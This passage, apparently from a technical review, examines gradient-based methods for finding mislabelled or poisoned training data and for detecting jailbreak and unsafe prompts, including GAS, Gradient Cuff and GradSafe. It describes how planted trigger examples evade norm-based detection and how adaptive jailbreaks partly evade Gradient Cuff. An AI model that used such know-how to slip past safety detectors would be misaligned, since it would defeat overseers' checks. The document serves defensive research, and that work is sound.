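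The approach also worked on text. The researchers flipped 20 per cent of the labels in four language datasets and kept the 70 per cent of examples that each method rated best. The isolation forest gave the best results on three datasets and tied with self-influence on the fourth.

Chhabra and colleagues' most striking result is harder to interpret, because their method used information about which training prompts were of the same type and TracIn did not. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on 900 prompts of ten types, and tried to match new prompts to training prompts of the same type. Their method, which trained a separate isolation forest on each type, scored an AUC of 1.000, while TracIn at the final checkpoint scored 0.72 on mathematics problems.

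In all the removal tests, "harmful" means harmful to accuracy. An example that teaches a model to give dangerous advice may be well written and easy to predict, in which case its gradient would not be unusually large.

### Planted examples with small gradients

An attacker who plants examples in a training set wants the model to learn them. If the attack succeeds, the model fits those examples, so their loss is low and their gradients are small.

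Training examples can strongly influence a model even when their gradients are relatively small. Hammoudeh and Lowd added 150 handwritten zeros, all labelled "aeroplane", to a training set of frog and aeroplane photographs. The zeros clearly controlled how the model classified other zeros. Models trained without them misclassified handwritten digits about half the time, as guessing would, while models trained with them classified every zero as an aeroplane. Yet the zeros' typical loss was often several orders of magnitude below that of the photographs, and the ratio of the gradient norms closely followed the ratio of the losses.

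The dot product can rank a frog above a planted zero, because a much longer gradient can score higher even if it points mostly in a different direction. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty.

The planted examples also make one another harder to detect. Each has a low loss partly because the model has learned from the other 149, so deleting just one would change little, as with the duplicated sentences discussed earlier.

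Their remedy, renormalized influence, replaces each gradient in an influence formula with a vector of length 1 in the same direction. Applied to TracIn, this gives a sum of cosines over checkpoints, which they call gradient aggregated similarity (GAS):

$$\text{GAS}(q, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \cos\big(g_q(\theta_i),\, g_z(\theta_i)\big)$$

Using several checkpoints matters because the planted examples must move the model towards the attacker's goal at some point in training, even if their gradients reveal little by the end. GAS identified the zeros better than any other score in the experiment.

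They then tried four published attacks. GAS found the planted examples almost perfectly in two of them. One used recordings of spoken digits that began with a short burst of noise, and the other hid 50 altered sentences among some 67,000 from film reviews. In the remaining two attacks, both on image classifiers, GAS found most of the planted examples. Gradient norm alone would have been a poor guide. Among the spoken digits, many clean recordings had larger gradients than any planted one, so a detector that removed the examples with the largest gradients would have removed clean recordings first.

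A test without planted examples gives more general support for normalizing. For each test photograph, Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the training images that a score ranked highest and trained 20 new models on the rest. More frequent errors on that photograph meant the score was better at identifying the images that mattered. On average over five pairs of classes, the normalized scores did at least as well as the originals, however much data the researchers removed. But Wei and colleagues generally found Grad-Dot more accurate than Grad-Cos when they left out one example at a time, so the better score may depend on whether an engineer removes single examples or groups.

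Gradient size therefore helps identify data that the model has failed to fit, but it is misleading for data the model has already learned. Checking early checkpoints would help only if the planted examples still had a high loss then, but Hammoudeh and Lowd note that models tend to learn such examples faster than clean data.

### Gradient Cuff

Gradient size has also served as a warning sign for prompts. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) uses it to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's safety training. Unlike the per-example gradients discussed so far, this gradient measures how the model's behaviour changes with small changes to the prompt while the parameters stay fixed.

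A language model that picks its words partly at random may refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next. The refusal loss of a prompt $x$ is the probability that the model doesn't refuse. To estimate it, the method generates $N$ responses and counts those containing phrases typical of a refusal:

$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of refusals}}{N}$$

In the first step, the method rejects the prompt if $f(x)$ is below 0.5, which means that the model refused more than half the time. The second step deals with the prompts that remain. It adds a small random vector to the embedding of every token (the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model), generates $N$ new responses and records how much $f$ changes. After doing this for $P$ random vectors $u_i$, it estimates the gradient as

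$$\hat g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{f(x + \mu u_i) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u_i$$

where $\mu$ is a small step size, and rejects the prompt if the norm of $\hat g(x)$ is above a threshold. The developers set the threshold on harmless prompts, so that the method rejects no more than a chosen share of them, such as 5 per cent.

The method is based on the idea that a jailbreak barely gets past the model's safety training, so a small disturbance often restores the refusal. Hu and colleagues plotted the refusal loss around harmful and harmless prompts and found that it was steeper around the harmful ones. They then tested the method on six kinds of jailbreak, using 100 harmful requests, and on 100 ordinary prompts.

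| Model | Steps used | Jailbreaks rejected | Ordinary prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | First only | 69.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Both | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | First only | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | Both | 74.3% | 3.4% |

The second step clearly helps, but the slope may not be the reason. In these experiments, $N$ and $P$ are both 10 and $\mu$ is 0.02. Suppose the model refuses a prompt 20 per cent of the time and small disturbances don't change that rate, so the true slope is zero. Two estimates of $f$ from ten responses each will typically differ by about 0.18, and dividing by 0.02 turns this into an apparent slope of 9. If the model never refuses a prompt or its disturbed versions, the estimated slope is exactly zero. The second step may therefore be picking out prompts that the model sometimes refuses, whether or not the refusal loss is steep around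 them. A good control would use the same 110 responses to measure only the refusal rate, and reject prompts whose rate exceeds a threshold well below one half.

Attackers who know about the method can partly evade it. Hu and colleagues adapted three of the attacks to lower the gradient norm. Two gained little, but the method's rejection rate for the third, PAIR, fell from 69 to 36 per cent on Vicuna. Llama Guard, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe text, rejected 77 per cent of the original jailbreaks on Vicuna and 76 per cent on Llama-2, along with 4 per cent of ordinary prompts in each case. The gradient method did better than Llama Guard on one model and slightly worse on the other. The method's developers produced all these figures using two small models released in 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models.

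Later work has kept the norm but changed what it measures. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2026) describes a method that computes a gradient norm for each token of the prompt, using a loss for affirmative replies.

### Testing size and direction separately

These experiments mostly compare scores that differ in several ways at once. Xia and colleagues compared the dot product with the cosine and reported text lengths, but did not select data by norm alone. In their photograph experiment, Chhabra and colleagues tested detectors that use only size and one that can use both size and direction, but none that uses only direction.

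A more decisive experiment would compare, on the same data, a detector that uses only the gradient's norm, one that uses only its direction, and one that uses both. It would also need safe and unsafe examples of similar length, because if most unsafe examples have short answers and most safe ones have long answers, the norm will separate them even if it contains no information about safety.

If size is noise, the norm-only detector should have an AUC close to 0.5 among examples of equal length, and adding the norm to the direction should not help. If size is a warning sign, the norm-only detector should do clearly better than chance, and the combined detector should beat the direction-only one. A fourth detector that sees only the loss would show whether the gradient is worth computing. For training data, researchers would also need to repeat the comparison at several checkpoints and with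 different kinds of bad data, since mislabelled examples tend to have large gradients and successfully planted examples tend to have small ones. Averaging over both kinds could make the norm look useless even if it separated each kind from clean data perfectly.

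## Which layers give the most useful gradients?

Researchers rarely use a model's whole gradient. For a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, one gradient takes up about 4.7 gigabytes (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026, *Select or Project?*). Random projection shrinks the gradient, but requires computing all of it first. Many researchers instead keep only the gradients for a few layers.

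For years, researchers usually used the last layer. It tends to be small, and its gradient takes little computation because the calculation works backwards from the output. The saving is even greater for influence functions, which also need the curvature of the loss. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) timed an influence function on a small text classifier. Preparing each training example took 0.002 seconds for the last layer, which has 440 parameters, and 3.52 seconds for a layer with 6,400. At those rates, preparing 50,000 examples would take about two minutes for the last layer and about two days for the larger one.

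*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) found that scores from early, middle and late layers correlate only weakly. The choice of layers can therefore change which examples an engineer removes.

### The cancellation effect

Yeh and colleagues argue that the last layer is a poor choice because many training examples push its parameters in opposite directions. These pushes cancel out, so training barely moves the parameters, but TracIn still counts each example's push in full when it scores that example. Yeh and colleagues call this the cancellation effect.

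Suppose a logistic regression with one weight per word sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It trains on "great film", labelled positive, and "dull film", labelled negative, and currently assigns the correct label a probability of 0.5 for the first review and 0.6 for the second. The first review's gradient is −0.5 on the weights for "great" and "film", and the second's is +0.4 on the weights for "dull" and "film". The two gradients add up to only −0.1 on the weight for "film", which both reviews share.

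The query "superb film", labelled positive, has a gradient of −0.5 on each of its words. Its dot product is 0.25 with the first review and −0.2 with the second. Both scores come entirely from "film", which has nothing to do with whether a review is positive and whose weight hardly changes.

To measure the effect for a set of weights $W$, Yeh and colleagues divide the total length of the examples' gradients by the distance that the weights actually move, adding up both over checkpoints $c$:

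$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_c \sum_z \eta_c\, \|\nabla_W\, \ell(z, \theta_c)\|}{\sum_c \|W_{c+1} - W_c\|}$$

For a single update in the film example, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 for "film" and 1 for "great" and "dull".

They calculated the ratio for a small convolutional network that sorts AG News articles into four topics. Cancellation was worst for the biases, the constants added to each unit's output, which affect nearly every example. Only 102 of the network's 21,222 parameters outside the word embeddings were biases. Their gradients still added up to slightly more than those of all the other weights, but the biases moved only a sixth as far.

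Yeh and colleagues then left out the biases and used a retraining test to compare layers. For each test article, they retrained the model without the highest-scoring training articles, which should lower its output for the correct topic, or without the lowest-scoring ones, which should raise it.

| | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between two examples' gradients | 0.035 | 0.075 | 0.21 | 0.23 | – |
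| Cancellation ratio | 1,863 | 2,019 | 3,126 | 2,966 | 2,368 |
| Change after removing the highest-scoring articles | −0.077 | −0.075 | +0.012 | −0.016 | −0.065 |
| Change after removing the lowest-scoring articles | +0.045 | +0.022 | +0.006 | −0.032 | +0.046 |

The first layer alone did about as well as all the layers together. The last layer did badly, and removing the articles it scored lowest even moved the output the wrong way. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to later layers applying "shared logic" to every example, which makes the gradients of unrelated examples more alike. The effect resembles the common direction that Han and colleagues found in music models, but its strength depends on the layer.

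The layers with the most similar gradients also have the most cancellation, which is odd because gradients that point the same way should add up. Both can happen if the gradients differ greatly in length. If nine examples have a gradient of +1 on some weight and a tenth has −9, the sum is zero, but the average cosine over all pairs is 0.6. This could easily happen in trained classifiers, which have many short gradients and few long ones.

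In that case, long gradients cause some of the last layer's problems. Another experiment by Yeh and colleagues, on a toxic-comment classifier, supports this. Of the 100 training comments with the highest last-layer scores, an average of 49 were also in the top 100 when ranked only by how strongly the loss depended on the model's output, and 22 were in the top 100 when ranked by the similarity of the comments' final activations. Their retraining tests did not include the cosine of last-layer gradients, so they don't show how much of the problem was due to length.

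### Scoring with word embeddings

The first layer of a language model is usually its word embedding, a table with one row of numbers for each token. Yeh and colleagues' method, TracIn-WE, applies TracIn to this table alone. The product formula for linear layers shows what it computes. The input to this layer is 1 for the token in question and 0 for all others, so two tokens' inputs have a dot product of 1 if they are the same token and 0 otherwise. At one checkpoint, and leaving out the learning rate, the score becomes

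$$\sum_{w \,\in\, q \,\cap\, z} e_w(q) \cdot e_w(z)$$

where $e_w(z)$ is the derivative of the loss on $z$ with respect to the row for token $w$. Tokens that appear in only one of the two texts contribute nothing. This makes the score affordable even for BERT-base, whose table has 23 million entries, because a typical pair of texts shares only a few tokens.

This does more than count shared words, because each row's gradient has passed back through all the later layers and so depends on how the text uses the word. In one illustration, the word "not" contributed 0.34 to the similarity between examples containing "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read", but −0.05 when one of the examples used "not only" instead. Pairs with no words in common still get a score, because every text contains the same special tokens marking its start and end.

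Yeh and colleagues repeated the retraining test on BERT models trained to detect toxic comments, classify news topics, and predict whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). The table gives the average change in the output for the correct class after they removed the highest-scoring examples, so a more negative number is better. As a control, they replaced the last layer's similarity measure with TF-IDF, a standard measure of word overlap.

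| | Toxic comments | News topics | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, last layer | −0.013 | −0.021 | +0.006 |
| Word-overlap control | −0.067 | −0.090 | −0.004 |
| TracIn-WE, ten most important words per text | −0.099 | −0.174 | −0.198 |

Word overlap could account for at least half of the method's success on the first two tasks, but it accounts for almost none on MNLI, where a single "not" can reverse the answer.

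They also tried to correct the toxic-comment classifier's borderline mistakes by removing 50 training comments and retraining. This fixed a mistake 73 per cent of the time when the comments were chosen with word embeddings, and 33 per cent of the time when they were chosen by an influence function on the last layer. Retraining without removing anything fixed a mistake 30 per cent of the time, so choosing comments with the last layer barely helped.

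In the BERT models, however, Yeh and colleagues compared only the first and last layers. They also warn that their criticism of the last layer may not apply to models that generate text.

### Testing every layer with wrong labels

Vitel and Chhabra tested the layers in between. They used RoBERTa-Large (355 million parameters) and three larger models, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B, on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests such as judging whether a review is positive. For each task, they took up to 4,500 training examples, flipped 20 per cent of the labels, and trained LoRA adapters on the altered data. They then scored each training example by its average influence on up to 500 validation examples, removed the 30 per cent with the lowest scores, and retrained.

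They did this with ten random seeds for each part of the network: the word embeddings, four equal groups of layers, and the classification head, which outputs the label. They computed the scores with DataInf, cosine similarity, and TracIn at a single checkpoint (Grad-Dot).

The embeddings had the least cancellation, as Yeh and colleagues had found. In Mistral, the average cancellation ratio was 3.5 for the embeddings and 15.6 to 20.5 for other layers. But the ratio didn't predict which layers were useful. If cancellation ruined the scores, layers with higher ratios should have given lower accuracy after retraining. The rank correlation between ratio and accuracy ranged only from −0.1 to 0.2 for the three scores, in the three models where Vitel and Chhabra report it.

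They also prove that including weights with heavy cancellation can make it easier to tell a mislabelled example from a clean one. If we replace "dull film" in the film example with "fine film", wrongly labelled negative, and keep the gradients the same, the query "superb film" still gives the clean review 0.25 and the mislabelled one −0.2. Both scores still come from the weight for "film". Discarding that weight because of its cancellation would make both scores zero, so they would no longer distinguish the two reviews. The theorem guarantees only that at least one query benefits, and Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that other queries can do worse.

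They compared layers by win rate, the share of comparisons on the same task and seed in which one choice led to higher accuracy than another. The table shows the part of each network with the highest win rate, with layers numbered from zero.

| Model | DataInf | TracIn | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large (24 layers) | 18–23 | Embeddings | 12–17 |
| Llama-3.2 1B (16 layers) | 4–7 | Embeddings, top ten words | 0–7 |
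| Qwen-2.5 1.5B (28 layers) | 0–6 and 14–20 | 7–13 | 14–20 |
| Mistral 7B (32 layers) | 8–15 | 0–7 | 0–7 |

Vitel and Chhabra recommend early to middle layers for the larger models. In Mistral, the best layers beat the worst, usually the classification head, by 10 to 15 per cent on most tasks. The gap was small on a paraphrase task, where every choice gave an accuracy between 69 and 72 per cent, and large on film reviews, where cosine similarity gave 88.9 per cent with layers 8–15 and 57.2 per cent with the classification head. A badly chosen layer can therefore do far worse than removing examples at random, which gave 80.8 per cent on the film reviews.

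Two of the models don't fit the recommendation. In RoBERTa, later layers worked best for DataInf and the cosine, while TracIn did best with the embeddings. Yeh and colleagues' advice therefore held for TracIn, the score they had studied, in the model most like theirs. In Llama, no choice of layers beat random removal when Vitel and Chhabra averaged the scores. Random removal had a win rate of 0.64, compared with 0.63 for the best choice, DataInf on layers 4–7. Many mislabelled examples received some of the highest scores, as if they were especially helpful. Vitel and Chhabra suspect that Llama has too few layers for the method to work well.

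The comparison may also be unfair to embeddings. Vitel and Chhabra froze the embedding table during training, so its gradients describe updates that training never applied. Yeh and colleagues trained the embedding table in their main experiments.

### Ranking and voting instead of averaging

To decide which training examples to remove, an engineer has to combine each example's scores across hundreds of validation examples and several layers. Engineers usually average the scores, but a single large score can distort the average. Suppose a mislabelled example scores −2 for three validation examples and +10 for a fourth, while a clean example scores 0.5 for all four. Their averages are 1 and 0.5. The clean example has the lower average, so the engineer would remove it first, even though the mislabelled example scored lower for three of the four validation examples.

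Vitel and Chhabra tried two alternatives. Rank aggregation sorts the training examples separately for each validation example and layer, then adds up their positions. Voting also sorts them, but gives $k$ votes to the lowest-scoring example, $k-1$ to the next, and so on down to zero, then removes the examples with the most votes. They set $k$ to the number of examples to remove, so an example in the upper 70 per cent of a list gets no votes from it. The table shows how this changed the win rates in Mistral, where random removal scored 0.43.

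| | Average | Rank | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, layers 0–7 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| TracIn, classification head | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| DataInf, layers 8–15 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| DataInf, classification head | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Cosine, layers 8–15 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Voting greatly improved TracIn and DataInf and removed most of the gap between layers. TracIn's win rates ranged across layers from 0.27 to 0.59 with averaging and from 0.73 to 0.83 with voting. On one task, voting raised accuracy with the classification head's scores from 71.0 to 83.8 per cent, so the head's gradients must have contained useful information. Much of the apparent difference between layers probably arose because a few large scores distorted the average more in some layers than in others.

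Rank aggregation and voting also ignore validation examples that the model gets wrong. This can't explain why voting does better, since rank aggregation did no better than averaging for most of these scores. Voting may do better because it uses only the bottom of each list, and the order of the examples in the middle could be mostly noise.

Voting made the cosine perform worse in every part of Mistral except the classification head. One likely reason is that cosines stay between −1 and 1, so voting has no huge scores to suppress. Another is that many of Mistral's mislabelled examples had cosines in the middle of the range, where they would get few votes. This explanation fits a test on Qwen, where the cosine found more of the wrong labels as $k$ grew beyond about 50, while TracIn and DataInf found fewer. When $k$ equals the size of the training set, voting gives the same order as rank aggregation,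 which worked better for the cosine.

An exception to this pattern appeared when Vitel and Chhabra tested Llama again using only one kind of adapter weight in layers 8 and 9. Cosine similarity with voting did best in that test and beat random removal on average.

Trying every combination of layer, score and voting rule takes a lot of retraining. A guide that takes less compute is the share of the flipped labels that fall in the lowest-scoring 30 per cent. With averaging, this share's correlation with the final accuracy was between 0.4 and 0.7. Nobody knows in advance which labels are wrong in real data, so an engineer would have to plant some errors to use this measure.

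### What different layers respond to

Accuracy after retraining shows which layers are useful, but not what makes two examples similar in each layer. The best-known evidence on this comes from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), which computed influence functions for models of up to 52 billion parameters. With EK-FAC, the total influence is a sum of contributions from separate layers. The paper used only the feed-forward blocks, which sit between the attention blocks.

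Influence was spread almost evenly across the largest model's layers when averaged over 50 queries, but not for individual queries. It was mostly in the upper layers when the model completed a famous quotation or a simple fact, and mostly in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation.

Grosse and colleagues then restricted the scores to a third of the layers at a time. One query completed the sentence "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". The top passages from the lower and upper layers both contained that phrase, while the top passage from the middle layers discussed the trade deficit, personal income and consumer confidence without mentioning the index. For a query about a superintelligent machine, a high-scoring passage from the upper layers was about business management and shared the phrase "survive and thrive", while one from the middle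 layers was about a robot disabling its own off switch. They conclude that scores from the final layer alone are likely to miss important influences. They did not retrain the model without these passages, so the examples don't show which layers' scores are correct.

*Select or Project?* seems at first to contradict this. Hinterleitner and colleagues rewrote 988 training examples and checked whether the gradient of each rewritten version had a higher cosine similarity with the gradient of the original than with the gradients of four similarly worded examples. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. They tested the full gradient of a model with 1.2 billion parameters, and also the gradient of each of its 113 weight matrices separately.

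The full gradient found the original 99.3 per cent of the time when another language model paraphrased both the question and the answer. When the tested model wrote its own answer to the paraphrased question, the figure fell to 21.8 per cent, which, with 988 examples, is indistinguishable from guessing. In this harder test, the first and last layers did best and the middle layers did worst. The two results may be compatible, because if middle layers respond to a general theme, they could be good at finding related passages but bad at picking out the original from several similar texts.

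Hinterleitner and colleagues mainly wanted to compare random projection with selecting a few matrices. They added matrices one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the success rate. With less than 5 per cent of the parameters, they reached a success rate of 99.8 per cent on the paraphrases, and a small selection reached about 36 per cent in the harder version. Random projection reproduced the full gradient's cosines almost perfectly on the paraphrases, so it also reproduced the full gradient's weaknesses. Random projection took over 900 hours of computation, compared with about four for the selection. The 36 per cent is probably too optimistic, because they chose the matrices using the same examples on which they measured success. It is also unclear whether the original should always score highest in the harder version, since another example may have had more influence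 on an answer the model wrote itself.

Data selection experiments also provide evidence for the middle layers. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) selected training data using gradients from every third layer of LLaMA-2-7B in turn, then trained a model on each selection and tested it. It suggests that shallow layers respond more to words and grammar and deep layers more to output format, so the middle layers offer the best balance. That would fit the finding in *Form Over Content* that answer format strongly affects gradient similarity.

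### From wrong labels to unsafe content

What gradient similarity measures therefore depends on the layer, even for one model and one formula. Near the input, two texts need words in common to get a high score. At the output, the score depends heavily on whether they have the same answer. In the layers between, it can reflect something more general, but not necessarily the property an engineer is looking for.

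Most of the evidence on layer choice comes from detecting wrong labels. A flipped label contradicts the text it labels and most of the other training examples, but a harmful answer may contradict neither. So a layer that is good at detecting contradictions could be useless for detecting harm.

The best layers can differ between tasks even within the same model. Vitel and Chhabra also tested how well scores from Qwen and Mistral matched new instructions with training instructions of the same type, such as the same kind of mathematics problem. Early layers did worst, and layers 20–24 generally did best. On the wrong-label task, Mistral's best layers had all been in the first half of the network. Looking for training examples that resemble known unsafe ones is closer to matching instructions than to finding wrong labels, but the type of a mathematics problem is usually obvious from its wording,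 and harmful intent often isn't.

Someone building a safety detector would therefore have to use unsafe examples to choose layers, and to make finer choices such as which slices of parameters to compare, as GradSafe does. With 113 matrices to choose from, as in Hinterleitner and colleagues' experiment, some combination will look good partly by luck. The fair test is to choose the layers on one collection of unsafe examples and measure the detector on another, preferably with different topics and wording.

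## What gradient-based detectors of unsafe prompts respond to

GradSafe chooses its parameters with only four prompts. The two unsafe ones are a request for fake news about China and a jailbreak that ends with a request for a pornographic story. The two safe ones are requests for a cake recipe and a story about pets. In 2024 the detector did better than some tools trained on thousands of labelled examples. But its score may depend more on how likely the model is to refuse a prompt than on how harmful the prompt is.

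### From four prompts to a score

Xie and colleagues first pair each of these four prompts with "Sure" and compute the gradients on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model already trained to refuse harmful requests. They split the gradient of every weight matrix into rows and, separately, into columns, which gives about 2.5 million slices.

Within each slice, let $\bar g$ be the average of the two unsafe prompts' gradients. The method compares all four prompts with this average and subtracts the result for the safe prompts, $s_1$ and $s_2$, from the result for the unsafe ones, $u_1$ and $u_2$:

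$$\text{gap} = \tfrac12\big[\cos(g_{u_1},\bar g)+\cos(g_{u_2},\bar g)\big] - \tfrac12\big[\cos(g_{s_1},\bar g)+\cos(g_{s_2},\bar g)\big]$$

GradSafe keeps the slices where the unsafe prompts' average cosine exceeds the safe prompts' average by more than 1. A cosine is never more than 1, so the safe prompts' average must be negative in these slices. This means the safe prompts' gradients tend to point away from the unsafe ones there, not just in unrelated directions. About 12 per cent of the rows and 4 per cent of the columns pass, or roughly 200,000 slices.

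GradSafe scores a new prompt by averaging the cosines between the prompt's gradient and $\bar g$ over the slices it kept, and flags the prompt if the average exceeds 0.25. A second version, GradSafe-Adapt, trains a logistic regression on the individual cosines of labelled prompts.

Four prompts are very few for choosing among 2.5 million slices. If each prompt's gradient pointed at random in one of two opposite directions in every slice, the two unsafe prompts would agree half the time. Both safe prompts would point the other way in a quarter of those cases, so one slice in eight would pass by chance. Real slices are more varied, but a large number of passing slices still isn't evidence that they have anything to do with safety, and only tests on new prompts can provide that evidence.

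### The original results

Xie and colleagues used two test sets. ToxicChat contains prompts from real users, about 7 per cent of them toxic. XSTest tests whether models mistake safe prompts for unsafe ones, and has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The table gives the AUPRC of each detector. Random guessing would score about 0.07 on ToxicChat and 0.44 on XSTest.

| Detector | ToxicChat | XSTest |
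|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.487 | 0.713 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.604 | 0.779 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.889 |
| GradSafe | 0.755 | 0.936 |

These results were strong for their time but are now dated, since both the model and the rival detectors are several generations old. Even then, GPT-4 did slightly better on XSTest when simply asked whether each prompt was safe, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.921, compared with 0.900 for GradSafe.

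When Xie and colleagues used the whole gradient as one long vector instead of selecting slices of it, the AUPRC on ToxicChat fell from 0.755 to 0.633, which is still about as good as Llama Guard. Selecting slices therefore helped, but exactly which slices are selected may not matter much. The safe reference prompts affect only that selection, and drawing them at random from a pool of ten hardly changed the AUPRC on XSTest (0.934, with a standard deviation of 0.002). The AUPRC varied more when the unsafe reference prompts were drawn at random (0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.042).

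Another detector is further evidence that the signal is spread widely. *SafeQuant* (Padakandla, Babar and colleagues, 2025) also uses the gradient of "Sure", but only from the last five blocks of the network. For each neuron, it marks the positions of the 200 largest entries, ignoring their signs, and trains a classifier on a compressed version of the pattern. Its F1 score was 0.85 on ToxicChat, where GradSafe scored 0.71, and 0.85 on XSTest, where GradSafe scored 0.90. A control that kept randomly chosen entries scored 0.76 and 0.79. The comparison with GradSafe is uneven, because GradSafe had only four labelled prompts while both versions of SafeQuant had a labelled training set. Still, a random sample of the gradient would not work this well if the signal were confined to a few parameters.

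### What the ablations suggest

Xie and colleagues call the parameters in the selected slices "safety-critical". They propose that unsafe prompts have similar gradients because training a model to answer "Sure" to any of them would disrupt its safety training. They tested this idea on XSTest by changing the reply and the model.

| Model | Reply | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | "Sure" | 0.936 |
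| Chat model | "I'm Sorry" | 0.914 |
| Chat model | "I" | 0.687 |
| Pretrained model, before safety training | "Sure" | 0.574 |

The pretrained model's result is the most informative because this model has the same architecture as the chat model and was presumably trained on much the same text about weapons, drugs and fraud, but was not trained to refuse requests about them. If gradients were similar mainly because unsafe prompts share a subject, the pretrained model should have scored much higher than 0.574, which is not far above chance.

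This fits Xie and colleagues' explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that the score largely reflects the model's tendency to refuse. The simpler explanation is an inference from the ablations and the form of the gradient, and Xie and colleagues did not test it directly.

### Why refused prompts have similar gradients

As in the linear classifier discussed earlier, the cosine between two prompts' output-layer gradients is the cosine of their residuals times that of their final activations. Every prompt has the same reply, so the residuals differ only in what the model would have said otherwise. Llama-2's refusals often begin with "I", as in "I cannot". Suppose that the model gives three prompts these probabilities for the first token, treating "Sure" as a single token and lumping all the rest together:

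| Prompt | "Sure" | "I" | Other | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | (−0.99, 0.97, 0.02) |
| Also refused | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | (−0.98, 0.95, 0.03) |
| Ordinary | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | (−0.45, 0.05, 0.40) |

The cosine between the first two residuals is almost exactly 1, while the cosine between the first and third is 0.60. The calculation doesn't use whether a prompt is harmful, so the first two prompts could be a request for a bomb recipe and a harmless question that the model wrongly refuses.

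The contrast in this example is somewhat too sharp, because real models spread the "other" probability over many tokens. If that probability were spread evenly over ten tokens, the cosine between the first and third residuals would rise to 0.76.

A general formula shows what the residual cosine measures. Let $q$ be the list of probabilities for every other first token, given that the model does not say "Sure". Each residual is then a positive multiple of a vector with −1 for "Sure" and $q$ for everything else, so the cosine between two residuals is

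$$\cos(r, r') = \frac{1 + q\cdot q'}{\sqrt{(1+\|q\|^2)(1+\|q'\|^2)}}$$

This always lies between 0.5 and 1. It is highest when the model's alternatives to "Sure" are the same for both prompts.

The cosine therefore doesn't depend on the probability of "Sure", only on how the remaining probability is divided. Suppose a model replies to a jailbreak with "Sure" with probability 0.90, "I" with 0.09 and something else with 0.01. The jailbreak mostly works, but its residual has a cosine of 0.997 with that of the refused prompt, because nearly all the remaining probability goes to "I", which begins a refusal. This could help a detector based on cosines catch some jailbreaks that the model would usually answer. Such a detector responds to the chance of refusing when the model doesn't comply, which can be high even when refusals are rare.

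The same arithmetic can explain why the reply "I" works badly. With "I" as the target, the residuals of the three prompts become (0.01, −0.03, 0.02), (0.02, −0.05, 0.03) and (0.55, −0.95, 0.40). The cosine between the two refused prompts is still 0.997, but the cosine between the first refused prompt and the ordinary one rises to 0.96, so it barely distinguishes refused from ordinary. "I'm Sorry" may work better because it has more tokens, and after "I'm" the model is likely to continue differently depending on whether it is about to refuse or help. Xie and colleagues instead propose that a clear acceptance or refusal activates the safety-critical parameters and a neutral "I" does not. The ablation is consistent with both explanations.

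All of this is exact only for the output layer. In earlier layers, the error signal is the residual passed back through the later weights, which can change its direction. GradSafe also uses slices of the gradient matrices instead of whole matrices. In a slice of the output layer's gradient, one of the two factors contributes only a plus or minus sign, so some slices depend on the residuals and others on the final activations. But the output layer calculates the first-token probabilities from those activations, so both factors are closely tied to what the model is about to output.

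### Harmful and harmless prompts with the same refusals

The strongest counter-evidence comes from research on over-refusal, where a model rejects a harmless request that looks dangerous. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked whether harmful prompts have similar gradients only because they have similar replies. They made three groups by pairing 200 harmful prompts with suitable refusals, 200 harmless prompts with the same refusals in shuffled order, and the same harmless prompts with helpful answers.

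For each group in Llama-2-7B-Chat, they found the ten directions that account for the largest share of the gradients' total squared length. A higher share means the gradients have more structure in common. They then centred each group's gradients and repeated the calculation.

| Group | Share in top ten directions | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, refusals | 0.78 | 0.59 |
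| Harmless prompts, same refusals | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Harmless prompts, helpful answers | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Using refusals as the replies nearly doubled the share for harmless prompts, from 0.29 to 0.57, so much of the shared structure comes from the reply. But even when the replies were identical, harmful prompts shared more structure than harmless ones, and subtracting the average didn't eliminate the difference, so something about the prompts themselves must also matter.

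The similarity among the harmful prompts' gradients need not come from harm. The experiment matched the replies but not the model's predictions, and a residual depends on both. For harmful prompts, the model already predicts a refusal, so its predictions are much the same each time. For harmless prompts, it predicts 200 different answers, and each gradient has to suppress a different one. The model's disposition to refuse could therefore also explain the result. The harmful prompts may also have been more alike in wording. And the experiment used full refusals, so it doesn't directly test the gradient of "Sure".

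A better control would be harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses. Chen, Hao and colleagues computed gradients for such prompts, but paired them with full helpful answers or refusals. The wrongly refused prompts had gradients more similar to those of harmful prompts when paired with refusals than when paired with helpful answers.

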